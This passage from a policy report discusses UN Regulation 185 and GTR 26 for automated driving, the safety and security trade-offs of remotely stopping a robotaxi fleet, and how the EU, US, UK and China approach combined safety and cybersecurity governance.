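The standard of a careful human driver is also hard to apply to attacks. It is sensible for missed signs, because a careful human would stop at the junction. But an attacker cannot take over 3,000 human drivers at once through a shared weakness, so human driving provides no comparable rate for a fleet-wide attack. The safety case needs another limit for that risk, and the security team is best placed to propose one.

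The new rules rely on the old ones for cybersecurity. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle-security products and so has an interest in the subject, describes cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155 and with Regulation 156 on updates. A manufacturer could therefore make separate but linked cases for safety and security, but would have to work out most of the links itself.

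According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in October 2026 that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and that its definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. Manufacturers need that definition to know which incidents to report.

#### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to do so. A country that has objected, or has said that it won't apply the regulation yet, isn't bound by it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is about six months too early for Regulation 185. The longer wait is normal, since new UN regulations from the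 forum's March 2026 session were expected to enter into force on 20 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026).

GTR 26 follows a different procedure. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum's vote formally establishes such a regulation, so GTR 26 dates from the vote on 24 June 2026. It creates no duties for manufacturers until a country adopts it in national law. Members are expected to start that process, and any member that decides it can't adopt the text must tell the forum why.

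### Remote termination

Remote termination disables a vehicle's automated driving from outside the vehicle until someone lifts the order. It is one of the best protections against a bad update, but it would also be a valuable target for an intruder.

Suppose a faulty update causes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours of driving. If a company has 3,000 robotaxis on the road and needs an hour to reach the right executive, the fleet will make three dangerous errors on average during that hour. The safety team therefore wants a command that one person on duty can send immediately.

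The security team worries about a false command to stop the fleet. If one sudden stop in 100 leaves a car somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing, halting all 3,000 cars would leave 30 in such places and block streets across several cities. The team therefore wants a fleet-wide stop to require several approvals and a key that stays offline.

One compromise is to require a second person to approve the command within ten minutes. This adds at most half a dangerous error on average, which seems acceptable for making one stolen password useless. The cars could also obey in groups, a tenth of the fleet each minute, which delays the average car by 4.5 minutes and adds about 0.2 errors. If staff notice a forged command before the fourth group stops, 2,100 cars keep running. The delay has to be built into the cars, because an intruder who controls the server could skip a delay programmed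 there. The command should also make each car look for a safe place to stop, instead of braking where it is.

An intruder may prefer to block a genuine stop command. To limit the effect, a designer could make each car renew its permission to drive every hour and pull over if it can't. Blocking the command would then delay the stop by an hour at most. But a long mobile-network failure, like the one Axios reported during San Francisco's power cut, would also stop the fleet, perhaps when emergency crews most need clear streets. A longer interval reduces that risk but gives the intruder more time. Neither a safety rating nor a security rating is enough to choose the interval, so remote termination needs a single argument that both teams sign.

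The UN texts don't yet help much with that argument. According to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The UK wants to distinguish remote termination from remote fleet management, remote assistance (which gives the car information) and remote driving. It also suggests requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened with Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights.

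The UK's list of drafting problems in GlobalAutoRegs includes "missing remote termination recording". If the car doesn't record a remote termination command, investigators may be unable to tell an authorised stop from a forged one or from an ordinary failure. The car should store the time, the identity behind the command, and the result of the signature check, which would cost almost nothing.

### Rules in the EU, the US, the UK and China

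The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. The accompanying small-series scheme limited registrations to 1,500 vehicles per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets the conditions for larger numbers, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

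The rule for automated valet parking addresses safety and security together without merging them entirely. The car may depend on sensors in the building, so the manufacturer must ensure that information from outside the vehicle is available and secure. This requirement covers both broken and hacked sensors. Testers must also check that somebody outside the car can override or deactivate the system.

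The detailed requirements for high-risk AI in the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to vehicles, as they do to most other high-risk products, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. One of these requirements covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, and names data poisoning and adversarial examples. If the Commission copies it into vehicle law, the EU will have a joint requirement for the perception model itself.

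The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, although Inside Global Tech considers GTR 26 a ready framework for one. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance's 15 possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance, but none has cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA has separate voluntary cybersecurity guidance from 2022, so the US seems likely to keep safety and cybersecurity apart, at least in its guidance. In practice, states have often exercised the power to take a fleet off the road, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

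The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard as the UN rules, that of a "careful and competent" human driver. It makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, allows the government to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and provides for inspectors who look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame. They could examine a crash before anyone knows whether it was an accident or an attack. Much of the Act still depends on secondary legislation.

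China told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs. China has a separate mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. That standard contains specific technical tests, whereas Regulation 155 relies more on audits. The tests give an authority firmer evidence about known attacks, but a manufacturer may be tempted to prepare only for them.

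### The Commission's proposals of October 2026

On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the new UN rules on safety management and in-service reporting. GlobalAutoRegs lists nine items, two of which relate most directly to stopping a fleet and learning from the incident.

One is an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect the whole fleet. After San Francisco's power cut, such a plan might have specified who clears the cars from junctions, in what order, and what happens if remote staff can't keep up. After a fleet-wide attack, the company needs the same plan with one more step. It must remove the intruder before the cars restart, because the attacker could otherwise strike again.

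The other is an explicit process by which findings on the road lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. If monitoring showed that cars miss stop signs in low sun, the manufacturer would have to correct the problem and the authority would have to consider whether the approval should stand. Without this process, an approval can remain valid after monitoring has shown that the evidence for it was wrong.

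None of the nine items mentions cybersecurity by name, although an attack is an obvious way for a whole fleet to fail. The items are only proposals, and the working group's agenda for its December 2026 session in The Hague includes in-service monitoring.

### What combined governance needs at minimum

The junction example suggests four arrangements that a company needs, whichever way it divides its documents.

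The safety and security teams need one shared list of hazards and threats. Each hazard, such as failing to stop at a junction, should appear once, with both its accidental and deliberate causes. If the safety case assumes that brake requests are genuine, the list should include the security claim that supports this assumption and name the person who must report when the claim no longer holds. The safety team would then reopen its case on the same day that a published break-in was recorded in the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) table.

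The company should also have one person or board review both the safety and security results for each change, decide whether to release it, and record the software's checksum with the decision. If the security team can release a patch and the safety team can release a new perception model independently, each may approve a change that undermines the other's evidence.

Safety and security teams need to triage incidents together, because nobody knows the cause at the start. Suppose a robotaxi runs a stop sign one evening. The safety team suspects low sun and begins to collect images, while the security team has seen a failed login on the same car and considers it routine. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but together they should prompt somebody to check the car's network messages that night. Joint triage is more urgent because the reporting duties differ. The new UN rules require prompt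 reports of critical events, while a report on attacks under Regulation 155 may come only once a year. A company that files an attack as a security matter could report it months later than if it had filed the same crash as a safety matter.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop the fleet. The company should name the role and its deputies, make sure one of them is always reachable, and decide in advance what evidence is enough to order a stop. It should also name who can lift the order, preferably a different person, because the person who stopped the fleet may face pressure to reverse the decision quickly.

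Two linked cases with these arrangements would meet most of the need. They can also coexist with separate regimes, provided the manufacturer links the cases. A fully merged argument seems worth the extra work only for the few functions where one team's fix creates a hazard for the other, such as remote termination, software updates and the authentication of brake requests.

### Cost, confidentiality and blurred responsibility

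Joint safety and security work can take a lot of time, depending on what the teams review together. A joint review of the nine brake hazards in the NHTSA study might take a few days, but reviewing each hazard in all 201 driving situations, at ten minutes a combination, would take every specialist about 300 hours. That would be hardest for smaller manufacturers, so the teams should review hazards and conflicting remedies together and do the rest separately.

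Confidentiality is a more serious objection to a merged case. A good security case lists weaknesses and explains which ones the company has accepted. If the cases are merged, every supplier, test house and authority that needs the safety argument might receive that list. The usual answer is to keep the details in the security case and give the safety team only the conclusion, its conditions and an expiry date. This protects the information, but safety engineers then have to trust a claim they can't check. An assessor with access to both files can reduce this problem. The UK considers the confidentiality provisions in the new UN rules too limited, and the Commission's October proposals include confidentiality rules for shared in-service data.

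Shared responsibility can also mean that nobody acts. If two managers must agree before the fleet stops, each can wait for the other while the cars keep driving. The EU's valet-parking rules avoid this by making the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the service. The Commission now proposes dividing duties between manufacturers and operators under the UN rules. That fits robotaxis better, since an operator may employ the remote staff and be the first to know that something is wrong. But it also creates a new boundary between the two companies, and each may see only part of a problem. For example, the operator might see the car run the stop sign while only the manufacturer can see the failed login.
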